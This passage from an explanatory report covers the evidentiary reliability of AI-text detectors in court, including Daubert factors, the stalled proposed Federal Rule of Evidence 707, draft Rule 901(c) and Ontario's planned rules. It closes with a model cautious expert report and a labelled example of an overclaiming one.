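The Regulator also separates observations from conclusions. "I found none of the material" is a fact, but "None of the material was present" may not be. Similarly, an examiner can report that the detector found no watermark, but should not report that the text never had one.

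### What US courts ask for, and proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, the judge decides under Federal Rule of Evidence 702 whether expert testimony is reliable enough to admit. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* lists the factors judges consider under the 1993 *Daubert* decision: whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely experts accept it.

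Rule 702 clearly covers an examiner who testifies using a detector. It is less clear what happens when a party offers the detector's output without an expert, for example through an administrator who pasted in an essay and printed the score. The proposed Rule 707 is meant for this situation. The revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) would hold AI output to the same reliability requirements as an expert's opinion. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

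The rule therefore covers less than the phrase "AI evidence" suggests. It would not apply to a threatening letter just because AI had written it, since the letter is not an expert opinion. It also does not address whether a disputed video is real. Federal rules of evidence do not bind a university panel or a prize committee, although either could adopt similar standards.

A note attached to the draft lists factors for judges to consider, several of which would be difficult for current detectors to satisfy. One is whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. Another is whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, which would be a problem for a watermark detector open only to approved organisations. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability has not been established,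 though validation studies showing a low error rate could be enough to establish it.

A low error rate is not enough, as the university's 10,000 essays show. A court also needs to know how often the detector flags AI text, and to weigh the result against the other evidence.

The rule was not in force in early December 2026 and may never be. The public could comment on the first draft from August 2025 to February 2026. On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee decided not to move forward for now. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, in June the committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October to consider whether the rule was needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that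 any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Critics of Rule 707 think existing rules are sufficient. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued the rule "would serve little purpose", and Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) notes that the American Bar Association called it redundant. Litigators, however, warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association saw the problem already occurring, especially in criminal cases. If they are right, the delay matters most to defendants who cannot afford an expert to challenge a printed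 score.

The Advisory Committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that a party claims is an AI fabrication. That party would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. A detector's flag might help to meet the first requirement, but on its own it could not settle the second. If an item had a 1 per cent chance of being fake before testing, it would still be slightly more likely to be real than fake after a flag with a likelihood ratio of 97. The committee has held this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen respondents to a survey of federal judges reported dealing with deepfake issues.

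Ontario has moved further. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported in early November that the province's Civil Rules Committee was drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text that month.

### A cautious report and an overclaim

The following wording would suit the article labelled "Claude" if Ms A, the person accused, said she wrote it without AI. The test counts are invented to match the rates in the worked example.

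> I compared the possibility that Claude wrote this article with the possibility that Ms A wrote it without AI. The detector labelled the article "Claude". In tests on articles of similar length, language and date, it gave that label to 990 of 1,000 articles by Claude and 10 of 10,000 by people. I therefore consider the result about 990 times more probable if Claude wrote the article than if Ms A wrote it unaided. This does not mean that Claude is 990 times more likely to be the writer, because that also depends on the other evidence, which I have not assessed. The detector gives the same label to at least 89 per cent of articles by another model, Kimi K3, so the result barely helps to distinguish between the two models. I have not addressed which version of a model wrote the article, who gave the prompt, or whether anyone broke a rule. I would need to reconsider my opinion if it emerged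 that Ms A had used AI to translate or edit her own draft.

An overclaim can start from exactly the same result. This one treats the detection rate as the probability of guilt, names a version the detector did not identify, ignores Kimi K3, and accuses a person on evidence about a text:

> Forensic analysis has established with 99 per cent certainty that Ms A used Claude Opus 5.5 to write this article. Every AI model leaves a unique fingerprint, and our software found it.
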